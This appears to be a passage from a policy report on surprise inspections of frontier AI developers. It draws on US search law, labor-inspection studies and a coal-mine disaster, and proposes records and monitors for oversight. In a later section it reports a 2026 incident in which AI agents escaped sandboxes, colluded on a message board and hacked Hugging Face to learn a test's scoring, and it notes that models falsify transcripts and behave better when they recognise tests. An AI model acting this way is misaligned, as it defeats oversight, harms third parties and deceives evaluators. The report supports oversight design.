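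| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explanations of algorithms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, on suspicion or complaint | If notice risks the evidence | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Mainly required reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | No | No | Audit reports and supporting files | Only through private verifiers |
| US and UK testing agreements | By consent | No | By consent | By consent | By consent |

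### What the US Constitution allows

Most leading developers are American, so the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would shape any serious inspection law. The Supreme Court has applied it to workplaces since the 1960s. The leading case on labor inspection, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), began when a federal safety inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical company in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked if anyone had complained. The inspector replied that the company had simply been picked by the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, and when the inspector had none, he kept him out of the back of the building.

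The Court sided with Barlow but made the warrant easy to get. The agency can get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the accident rate in that trade. It can also apply without telling the employer, so an inspector can still arrive unannounced with a warrant.

In some industries, inspectors do not need even a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the president of a Wisconsin quarry company turned away an inspector who was checking whether it had corrected earlier violations. The Court upheld warrantless inspections under the federal mine safety law, which requires unannounced inspections of every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. It did so because mining was dangerous and heavily regulated, and owners knew from the statute what to expect. The Court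 added that the regulation does not have to be old, since otherwise a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected this way.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court turned these ideas into a test. Police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. The Court held that officials may inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating it, if warrantless inspection is necessary for the regulation to work, and if the statute substitutes for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will occur and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

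In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept this category small by a 5–4 vote. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The majority found only four closely regulated industries in the Court's earlier cases: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A hotel must therefore have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty. Officers who fear tampering may guard the register in the meantime.

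Supporters of warrantless AI inspections could start from *Patel*'s reasoning about risk to the public. Frontier developers publish warnings that their models might help make weapons or escape control, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. Under *Dewey*, a new industry can qualify for warrantless inspection. Engineers can delete logs or move a training run in minutes, so surprise matters at least as much as it does in junkyard inspections. Congress could easily write a statute that covers companies above a computing threshold and limits inspectors to safety records, test results and the models themselves.

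The main argument against allowing the same kind of entry is that American law does not yet regulate AI development closely. Mines must meet detailed federal standards, whereas AI developers largely write their own safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's registration, audits and emergency orders would strengthen the government's case if it passed, but a court could still find self-written rules too loose to count as close regulation. AI companies' servers also hold customers' private conversations and commercial secrets, so searching them would be far more intrusive than inspecting a quarry.

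*Barlow's* also makes it hard to show that warrantless entry is necessary. If an inspector can get a warrant in secret, the company has no time to tamper with anything. The government would have to explain why taking a few hours to get a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection. After *Patel*, a statute that relied on warrantless entry would probably be litigated for years and might well be struck down.

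Congress could avoid that fight by requiring warrants, and it would give up little. The federal safety agency needs a plan for choosing which workplaces to inspect because it oversees millions of them. There are perhaps a dozen AI developers, so a neutral plan could be to inspect each of them several times a year on randomly chosen dates. A judge could approve that without any evidence of wrongdoing. Officers could secure the relevant records while the company challenged the warrant, much as the police may guard a hotel register. So the Fourth Amendment is a smaller obstacle to surprise inspections of American developers than the lack of a statute authorizing them.

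### The limits of territory

A warrant from a California judge has no legal force in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI has announced a large data center with local partners. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated the basic rule that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Convention No. 81 requires a ratifying state to inspect workplaces on its own territory but gives its inspectors no rights elsewhere.

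An entry right would therefore be most useful to the developers' home states, chiefly the United States and China. If the EU gave its officials a labor inspector's powers, they could search the Dublin offices of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the most important engineers and machines would still be in the United States. South Korea and the EU both require certain foreign developers to appoint a local representative, who can receive letters and pass on documents but cannot let inspectors into a server hall in Texas.

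Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate models through remote access to their weights and source code. This is weaker than a surprise visit, but the Commission can demand it of a developer anywhere in the world that wants to sell in Europe. A developer that refuses risks fines based on its worldwide revenue and the loss of the European market. EU competition officials made a similar demand in 2024, when they visited the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes on servers in China. Nuctech objected that Chinese law prevented it from complying, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

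A state can also gain entry to foreign sites by making access to its market depend on inspection. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India and China that make medicines for American patients. It cannot force entry, but under a 2012 law a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner delays or refuses an inspection, and the agency can then stop the drug at the border. The agency has usually inspected American factories unannounced, but it has often told foreign ones weeks ahead because inspectors need visas and travel arrangements. An AI inspectorate working abroad would have the same problem, and the notice would give developers time to delete evidence, which is much easier than rebuilding a production line.

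The host government can still refuse inspections. American export-control officers visit foreign buyers of restricted goods, including advanced chips, to check that the buyers are using the goods as licensed. The visits require local authorities' cooperation, and China's commerce ministry has sometimes delayed or prevented them. Washington can respond by restricting further sales to the buyer. A similar condition on AI chip sales could let American officials inspect data centers in countries that want to keep buying the chips, but it would not let European or Brazilian inspectors into one in Texas.

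## Do unannounced inspections work?

A country that wanted to send inspectors into AI companies unannounced would have to pass a new law, defend it in court and perhaps negotiate with other governments. Whether that is worth the trouble depends partly on whether inspections reduce harm, and partly on whether they work better without warning. Economists have studied the effect of inspections in ordinary workplaces with some care, but they have much less evidence on the effect of surprise.

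### Injuries after a visit

Inspectors tend to go to dangerous workplaces, so inspected companies have more injuries than others, and a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same company before and after a visit makes inspections look more effective than they are, because inspectors often come after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

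California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones, using data from 1996 to 2006. All were single-site companies in high-injury industries. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true fall in injury rates could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 18%. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

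A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated this evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew names, so they had to build a comparison group from all uninspected companies. Inspectors could also skip some workplaces on the list, perhaps for reasons related to safety. In the study's favor, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

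The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of the most dangerous workplaces outside construction to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, gives the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, meaning injuries that kept someone off work, over the inspection year and the next three years. OSHA visited only about 80% of the workplaces it had picked, so the estimated effect of an actual visit is a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries. The result fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.07).

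Within three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, which weakened the comparison. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. This estimate is higher partly because it covers a longer period, and probably also because it accounts for those extra inspections. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even on the lower estimate OSHA spent only about $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

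Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used another feature of the same program. OSHA put a workplace on its priority list if its injury rate passed a cutoff. In the 2017 version of the paper, Li and Singleton estimated that plants just above the cutoff were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected than nearly identical plants just below it. They divided the gap in later injuries at the cutoff by the gap in the chance of inspection. This gave an estimate that each inspection prevented about 1.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers, a drop of around 20%, counting only cases that kept someone off work or moved them to other duties.

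The drop lasted only for the year after the inspection and appeared mostly in manufacturing, and the estimate applies only to plants near the cutoff. When Li and Singleton used the 2007 data alone, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. So the two studies of the OSHA program disagree about how long the benefit lasts, though both suggest that inspections prevent some injuries. If the benefit fades within a year, an AI inspectorate would do better to visit often than to make one thorough visit.

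### What Brazilian employers do next

Research on Brazil has looked mainly at jobs and wages. *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 1.3 million inspections from 2007 to 2017. Labor auditors visited around 5% of registered establishments each year without notice. Employers could not know when a worker would complain or how long the local office would take to respond, so the timing of a visit was close to random. The researchers could therefore compare establishments that auditors had already inspected with those they inspected later.

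Within three years of a visit, inspected establishments employed 7.8% fewer people, mainly because they hired less, though fewer people also left. Even employers who received no penalty shrank. Lira and colleagues think the visit itself made owners expect more enforcement, so they adjusted before anyone fined them.

The workers did better than the establishments. Inspections did not reduce workers' long-run chances of having a registered job. Those who stayed with an inspected employer ended up with wages about 5% below those of similar workers elsewhere, while those who left gained, mostly by moving to companies that paid better. The data cover only registered jobs, so the study cannot show what happened to people working off the books.

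Almeida and Carneiro (2012), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality*, found a similar trade-off across places in Brazil. Where inspections are frequent, registered workers in effect pay for legally required benefits by accepting lower wages. Wages at the bottom cannot fall much further, so the lowest-paid registered jobs become more attractive, and some unregistered workers want to move into them. Santos, in *Labor Market Regulation and Informality*, found that Brazilian firms caught with unregistered workers grew more slowly for several years.

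The difference between California and Brazil probably comes largely from what the inspectors were enforcing. A safety inspector may require a guard on a machine, while a Brazilian auditor can also uncover years of unpaid payroll contributions, which may cost an employer far more than the fine. An AI inspectorate that checked test records would be a modest burden on developers, but one that could make a developer repeat months of safety testing would be a large one. Frontier developers could afford the expense but would object more to the delay, because their rivals would keep working. People who think AI is moving too fast would not see the delay as a drawback.

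### The effect of surprise

These studies cannot show how much surprise adds to the effect of an inspection. American and Brazilian inspectors normally arrive unannounced, so the researchers were comparing a surprise visit with no visit. To isolate the effect of surprise, they would have needed a third group of employers who knew the date in advance. No one seems to have run such a trial of labor inspections, so the evidence on surprise is indirect and comes from hospitals, fish markets and drug factories.

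Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) ran the most careful comparison in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. They recruited 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals and gave each one a date for a closing meeting, so every hospital expected its survey in the two days before. Eleven hospitals were surveyed then. At the other twelve, the surveyors arrived about three months early. In both groups, a doctor and a nurse checked the same 113 indicators, on topics such as patient identification and medicine handling.

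The hospitals complied fully on 96.0% of checks in the unannounced surveys and 96.5% in the announced ones. Chance could easily explain the gap. The trial was designed to detect a difference of five percentage points, and the results rule out one that large.

The Danish hospitals' results, however, were to stay private and would not affect accreditation, so managers who knew the inspection date may not have prepared at all. The standard was also easy enough that almost every hospital met it. An AI developer that risked a fine or a delayed release would have much more reason to prepare for an announced inspection. The only earlier study, an Australian pilot, suggested that more organizations would fail if surveyors came at short notice.

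Fish sellers in Chile did have money at stake. Each September, the government bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species that reproduces that month. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the fisheries agency to vary how often inspectors visited markets and how predictable the visits were, then sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Predictable visits became less effective over time because vendors learned the schedule and sold hake on other days.

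Frequent visits also worked less well than occasional ones. The researchers' model of the vendor's choice helps explain why. Let *v* be the gain from selling the fish, *p* the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, and *F* the fine. A vendor who sells openly can expect *v* − *pF*. One who hides the fish pays a cost *c* and, if inspected, escapes the fine with probability *g*, so can expect *v* − *pF*(1 − *g*) − *c*. Hiding is better than selling openly when *pFg* is greater than *c*. Vendors learn a little more about where inspectors look from each visit, so *g* rises, and eventually *pFg* exceeds *c*.

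This experiment tested predictable schedules, but vendors got no advance notice of individual visits. Even so, the lesson about learning applies fairly strongly to AI developers. If an inspectorate visited the same dozen companies several times a year, their staff would soon learn what it looked for, so it would need to vary what it examined as well as when it came.

Drug factories seem closer to AI companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually given foreign factories, but not American ones, advance notice of inspections. *US FDA to soon start unannounced inspections*, from RAPS, a trade association for regulatory specialists, reports that a House committee objected to this difference and told the FDA to restart a pilot of surprise visits in India and set one up in China. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that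 the FDA planned to use pilots to evaluate the effect of arriving unannounced, but that the pandemic had delayed the pilots. By April 2022 the surprise visits had resumed in India but not in China, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would extend surprise visits to more foreign factories. Its commissioner called the old practice a "double standard" that favored foreign companies. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it does not show how many more violations inspectors find when they arrive unannounced. Comparing Indian inspections before and after the change would show this only if the agency had chosen the factories at random.

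Some evidence also favors giving notice. When the FDA demanded records before visiting, inspectors made more findings, although the inspections took no less time, according to *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* in Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication. Inspectors who have read the files know what to ask. But the request tells the company to expect a visit, so, as with severance-fund payments in Brazil, it suits only evidence that the company cannot alter.

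### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in Montcoal, West Virginia, killed 29 miners and injured two. It was the worst US coal mine disaster in 40 years. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine. Federal mine safety law prohibited anyone from giving advance notice of an inspection.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) made 40 spot inspections of Upper Big Branch between January 2009 and the explosion, in addition to the regular quarterly ones. In the 2009 fiscal year it issued more orders there for the more negligent kinds of violation than at any other coal mine in the country.

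After the explosion, MSHA investigators interviewed 269 people and learned that guards at the gate raised the alarm when inspectors drove onto the property. Dispatchers then called the crews underground by radio or mine phone. Several dispatchers testified that senior managers had told them to do so, and one described it as simply part of the job. Inspectors still had to travel to where the miners were working, which gave the crews a warning of "an hour or more from gate to section", according to an MSHA briefing.

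The crews used that hour to tighten the curtains that steer air to the coal face and to fix what hazards they could. Managers redirected air to the section where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners elsewhere. If a crew could not fix a problem in time, the foreman shut the section down so the inspector never saw it in operation.

The company also falsified the records inspectors could read. The law required it to list every hazard in an examination book open to inspectors and miners, but managers wrote some hazards only in internal production and maintenance reports. They also reported an accident rate of 5.81 for 2009, against a national rate of 4.04, and MSHA's later audit raised the mine's rate to 10.24.

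That kind of false reporting is a problem for the injury studies too. Li and Singleton used injury rates that employers reported themselves. They argued that concealment was unlikely to explain their result, partly because OSHA rarely cited the inspected employers for bad record-keeping, but MSHA's audit showed that inspectors can miss bad records. Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims, which are harder for employers to suppress because injured workers file them to get paid.

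Miners at Upper Big Branch could have told inspectors that the mine was getting advance warning of inspections. MSHA ran a toll-free line for anonymous complaints, and the law protected miners who reported hazards. Yet the agency had received no complaint about conditions underground since June 2006. Miners testified that they feared for their jobs, and a senior company official had suspended a foreman who stopped production for an hour or two to repair the ventilation. Surprise inspections and complaints can each make up for the failure of the other, but the company had kept both from working.

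The explosion began at a machine that cut coal with rotating drums. Its worn bits probably heated the sandstone around the coal seam and ignited methane that had accumulated because of poor ventilation. The fire then reached coal dust that had built up throughout the mine. Crews are supposed to cover coal dust with crushed stone, called rock dust, so that it cannot burn. More than 90% of the 1,353 dust samples that investigators took in the affected area failed the legal standard.

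In October 2011 a federal jury convicted the mine's former security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, of lying to investigators about the warnings and of ordering a miner to dispose of documents. The evidence showed that he himself had told guards to warn the mine.

Advance warning doesn't explain everything that went wrong. An hour is long enough to redirect air, but not to clean up coal dust that has accumulated for weeks or months. Inspectors had found 49 violations involving combustible material and inadequate rock dusting in 2009 and 2010. KUNC's *Mine Disaster Probe Finds Intimidation, False Papers* (2011) reports that Clay Mullins, whose brother Rex died in the explosion, blamed state and federal regulators as well as the company. He said the accident would not have happened "if they had enforced the laws that they had." MSHA (2012) reviewed its own enforcement over the 18 months before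 the explosion and named advance notice among the main ways the company concealed its violations.

Surprise works only if the inspector, once seen, can reach the evidence before the company can alter it. At Upper Big Branch the inspector needed an hour to reach the evidence, which gave the crews enough time to change the airflow but not the coal dust.

An AI developer could react much faster than a mine, because a message from the front desk would reach its engineers within seconds and they can delete logs in minutes. By the time an inspector had signed in and waited for the company's lawyer, surprise would do little to protect digital evidence. A ban on tip-offs would help, although a ban did not stop the guards in West Virginia. Some evidence would survive the delay. For example, a developer that had skipped a three-week safety test could not run it while the inspector waited, though it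 might be able to forge the results.

### Measuring an AI inspectorate

Economists can detect a 9% fall in injuries because injuries are common. The failures that worry AI regulators most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are rare, and there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers.

Suppose, for illustration, that without inspections the AI industry would cause one catastrophe every 20 years on average, and that good inspections would halve the risk. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 61% if inspections did nothing and about 78% if they worked as hoped. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that inspections work, and getting a clear answer this way could take centuries.

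A trial would not help show whether unannounced inspections work on AI developers. If researchers inspected six developers and left six alone, they would probably see no catastrophe in either group. A serious failure at one company would also change how all the others behaved, so the groups would not stay separate. The OSHA lottery produced only a borderline result, even with 13,251 workplaces and many ordinary injuries.

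An inspectorate would have to count things that happen more often, such as false safety claims and late incident reports. Developers publish statements about the tests they ran and the safeguards they use, and inspectors could check a random sample of these against internal records, much as MSHA audited the mine's accident reports. The sample needs to be random because checking only suspicious claims would make the industry look worse than it is. To find late reports, inspectors could compare the date a developer's staff first noted an incident with the date the company reported it. Companies would argue about when they knew, but the dates in their own messages would limit that argument. Inspectors could also record how long developers take to fix a known fault, and whether the same fault turns up at the next visit.

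Near misses are also more common than catastrophes, so an inspectorate could count break-ins like those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in 2026. But better inspections would probably bring more cases to light, and this more honest reporting would make inspections look like a failure. The injury studies could have the opposite bias if inspected employers hide accidents, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

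All of these measures are less closely linked to disaster than dust samples are in a coal mine. Engineers know roughly how much rock dust will stop a coal dust explosion, so each failed sample indicates danger. Nobody has a comparable standard for AI, and a developer could report every incident on time and still build a model that escapes its control. Reducing false claims would still be worthwhile, since much of what the public knows about these models comes from the developers.

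The effect of surprise would be easier to measure than the effect of inspection as a whole. An inspectorate could randomly decide before each visit whether to warn the company, then compare what inspectors found on announced and unannounced visits. The Danish trial produced more than 16,000 measurements from only 23 hospitals, and checks within one hospital tended to give similar results, so the measurements carried less information than their number suggests. An AI inspectorate could reduce that problem by giving every developer both kinds of visit and comparing each company with itself. The results would also need to have consequences, which they did not in Denmark, because otherwise companies would have no reason to prepare for announced visits.

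## What could an inspector see at an AI company?

A labor inspector can see some violations directly, such as a chained fire exit or a dormitory that locks from the outside. Few violations at an AI company would be visible in this way. A model whose safety tests were skipped runs on the same chips as one that passed them, and it looks the same on an engineer's screen. An inspector would have to find the violation in the company's records or hear about it from staff.

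### The Hugging Face incident

The best public account of such records comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran copies of the models as agents, programs that work through a task on a computer over many steps. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

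METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used a shared software store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

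Signs of trouble appeared weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the first request for help on the agents' message board to 12 May, during a training run. Later that month an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test and the board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, engineers took the software store offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it, which also wiped the live board. The leaders of that response did not understand the board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, the agents had a new board a day later, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

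Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught this behavior, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a lab that tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the facts support the argument. Nobody would have run a pre-release test on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also found afterwards that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls that its customers get, so a tester who saw only the customer version would probably have missed the problem.

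Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it and how staff react to an alarm. Testing the model cannot reveal these risks. Outside testers also struggle to keep up with the finished models they do receive, because development is fast and computing is expensive, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

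### A model on its best behavior

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by Apollo's chief executive, gives rates of such awareness of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Because these are different models, the figures do not give a reliable rate of growth. Some models searched the test computer for the script that would grade them. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested and less when they strengthened it.

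The UK's AI Security Institute now tests for this awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety work. They also measured whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use, and whether they tended to do so.

A surprise visit can catch a factory owner unprepared, but a model may still recognize a test from its questions and behave well as a result. To address this, Apollo Research (2026) calls for giving outside testers deeper access, including access to a model's internal workings.

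Labor inspectors can check past conduct by reading last month's time sheets. An AI inspector could likewise read what a model did during ordinary work inside the company, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Many current models write out their reasoning as they go, and developers can save it. These records are imperfect, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers toward models that do not reason in readable text, which would leave an inspector much less to read.

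### Four violations and their traces

Suppose a developer lets its staff use a new model without running the safety evaluation that its published framework promises. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls such internal use a key source of both benefits and risks. A real evaluation leaves records of jobs on the company's chips and a large store of saved answers. Someone could write a false summary in minutes, and a capable model could invent the saved answers within a day. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own billing records, which the developer cannot edit. Those records do not show what the chips were doing, but the company's account has to match the hours billed. An unannounced visit adds little in that case, but it matters more if the developer owns the data center and controls all the evidence.

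A developer might also monitor its models less widely than its policy claims, using software, often another AI model, that reads what agents do and raises an alarm if they misbehave. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An inspector could find such a gap by comparing everything the company ran on a given day with what the monitors read. Engineers can switch on a monitor in minutes, so the inspector should check a past day, when it is too late to add monitoring. Choosing that day only after arriving protects the evidence better than an unannounced arrival does, because the company won't know which day's records to alter.

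Poorly protected weights come closest to a chained fire exit, because the fault is present during the visit. An inspector can read the list of people and programs that can copy the weights, and ask an engineer who shouldn't be on it to try opening the files. With warning, an administrator could remove names from the list in a minute, so surprise helps a great deal. A week's notice wouldn't be enough to fix deeper faults, such as a network that lets a hacker move from office laptops to the machines that store the weights. Finding such faults requires specialists who try to break in. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, includes government break-in tests of this kind, along with in-person inspections, in its strictest model for regulating AI companies' security.

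An incident that a company fails to report still leaves traces in its alarms, repair tickets and staff messages, and sometimes in the victim's records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack on its systems, but at first it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An inspector with access to both companies could have compared their records. Staff can delete messages in minutes, and some companies delete old chats automatically, so a visit soon after the event is much more useful than a later one. Private interviews may be the only evidence if an incident harmed nobody outside the company and the messages are gone.

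### Checking one model

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before anyone outside the testing team uses it.

The inspector first needs a complete list of the company's models. The safety team's list might leave out a research prototype that nobody plans to sell, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. So the inspector watches an engineer pull the list from the system that controls which models staff can use, then compares it with the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If those records include a large training run with no matching model, the company has to explain it.

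Next the inspector picks a model at random and looks up when staff outside the testing team first used it. Say it was 3 March. The company produces a test report dated 1 March, but according to the scheduler, the test jobs ran from 10 to 14 March. Staff had therefore been using the model for a week before the test began, and someone probably backdated the report.

Even if the dates had matched, the company might have tested the wrong version. Developers save many versions of a model during training. An engineer can run each saved file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. If the fingerprint in the test record differs from that of the model staff used, the company tested a different version. A late adjustment may be harmless, so the rules have to define how much change requires a new test.

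The inspector then reads a sample of the saved answers to see whether the test was a serious attempt, since a model may look harmless because the testers gave it fewer tools than the staff had. The inspector also talks alone with the engineer who ran the test and the manager who approved the model's use. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an automatic check that the access system counted as a person. If nobody can offer one, the inspector copies the entries and writes up the violation.

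All this would take days and cost money. Two METR staff and a researcher from the safety lab Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team had AI models do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. Jackson and Ford point out that the researchers relied on OpenAI's Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. An inspectorate would need its own budget for this, and preferably a model from outside the inspected company, run on machines inside it so that the transcripts stay on site.

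### The payroll book

Labor inspectors can check wages because the law requires every employer to keep wage records. An AI inspectorate would need similar records. The check above relied on a register of safety tests and a register of models, with their fingerprints and the date staff first used them. Checking for the other violations would require a daily record of what the monitors covered, a list of everyone able to copy the weights, and a log of alarms. The log should include alarms that staff closed without acting, and their reasons. At OpenAI, such a log would have included the alarm of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue.

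The law would also need to require companies to preserve evidence during repairs. OpenAI's engineers saved the old storage before they rebuilt the software store in July, so investigators could still study it. Less careful engineers might have wiped it while fixing the fault.

Records are worth more if nobody can change them unnoticed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes this case for the devices that would monitor AI chips. No such device will stop every determined government, he argues, so the sensible standard is the one nuclear inspectors use, in which tampering leaves a mark. For written records, engineers can get the same effect with a chain of fingerprints. Let *r<sub>n</sub>* be the latest entry, *H* the hash function and *h<sub>n−1</sub>* the previous fingerprint. The company computes

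*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*r<sub>n</sub>*, *h<sub>n−1</sub>*)

so each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on every entry before it. Every evening the company sends the latest one to the inspectorate. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that gives away essentially nothing about the entries. If someone later alters an entry from March, every fingerprint since March changes, and the latest no longer matches the one in the inspectorate's files.

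With such a chain, a warning call from the front desk would help the company much less than it did at Upper Big Branch, because staff could not quietly rewrite entries made before that day. The inspectorate would depend less on surprise, and could even send its questions in advance with little risk.

The chain cannot ensure that an entry is true, however, or reveal that one was never made. The managers at Upper Big Branch left hazards out of the official book from the start. The best protection is to compare the registers with records that somebody else holds, such as a cloud provider's bills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests another protection, in which several employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that the company is complying. The proposal was for a treaty to halt certain AI research, but it would suit safety records too,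 since several people would have to lie about a false entry, each at personal risk.

Requiring developers to keep everything forever would be expensive and would threaten privacy, because transcripts take up storage space and may contain customers' private conversations. Lawmakers could instead require developers to keep the short registers for several years, and full transcripts only of safety tests and internal use, for perhaps one year.

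### Could inspectors leak the weights?

Developers would object that inspectors are themselves a security risk. A foreign intelligence service would want an agent in the inspectorate who could copy the weights. An inspector could also learn a training method that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss the threats that deep outside testing creates for a developer's data, and the safeguards it would need. Outside testing can go wrong in other ways too, and OpenAI has disclosed that two of its external testing partners had incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the limits of the test.

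Most inspections would not require access to the weights. An inspector can check for all four violations from records and interviews. If an engineer tries to open the weights, the inspector can stop them before any download begins. Inspectors would also have a duty of secrecy like the one in C81, with criminal penalties for breaking it.

Companies could limit the risk further by having inspectors work in a reading room, on company machines with no outside connection. The FRONTIER Act's option to forbid notes goes too far, since an inspector could hardly prove a violation without them. As a compromise, the company could seal a copy of the evidence on its own premises, and the inspector would leave with only the copy's fingerprint. If the case reached court, the judge could order the company to produce the copy, and the inspector could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed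 it.

Governments could also require security clearances for inspectors, as they do for officials who handle nuclear secrets. Background checks catch some spies and discourage others. But they often take months, and rules on nationality would exclude many of the foreign engineers who understand frontier models. Losing those candidates would make hiring even harder for an inspectorate that already struggles to match AI salaries.

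Inspection is hardest when an inspector wants to test the model directly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the developer then wants to protect its model, while the tester wants to hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August trial of one solution. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, without seeing Google's secrets itself. Special hardware confirmed which code was running. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the setup, so an inspectorate that suspected a developer of cheating would want more control over the machines.

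Apollo Research suggests that an outsider examine sensitive training records and publish only a conclusion. That would be enough to reassure the public but not to impose a fine, because a company accused of a violation has a right to see and dispute the evidence.

### Visits or permanent presence

The United States has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes. Federal rules give them the same access as the plant's regular employees. Staff may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so an inspector can walk into the control room at night unannounced.

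An AI company has no single control room. Its engineers may work from home and its chips may be in another state, so a resident inspector would need an employee's computer account more than a desk. With permission to read the scheduler, alarms and staff channels, the inspector could follow events as they happened, without being delayed at reception. A few developers have voluntarily given embedded evaluators similar access.

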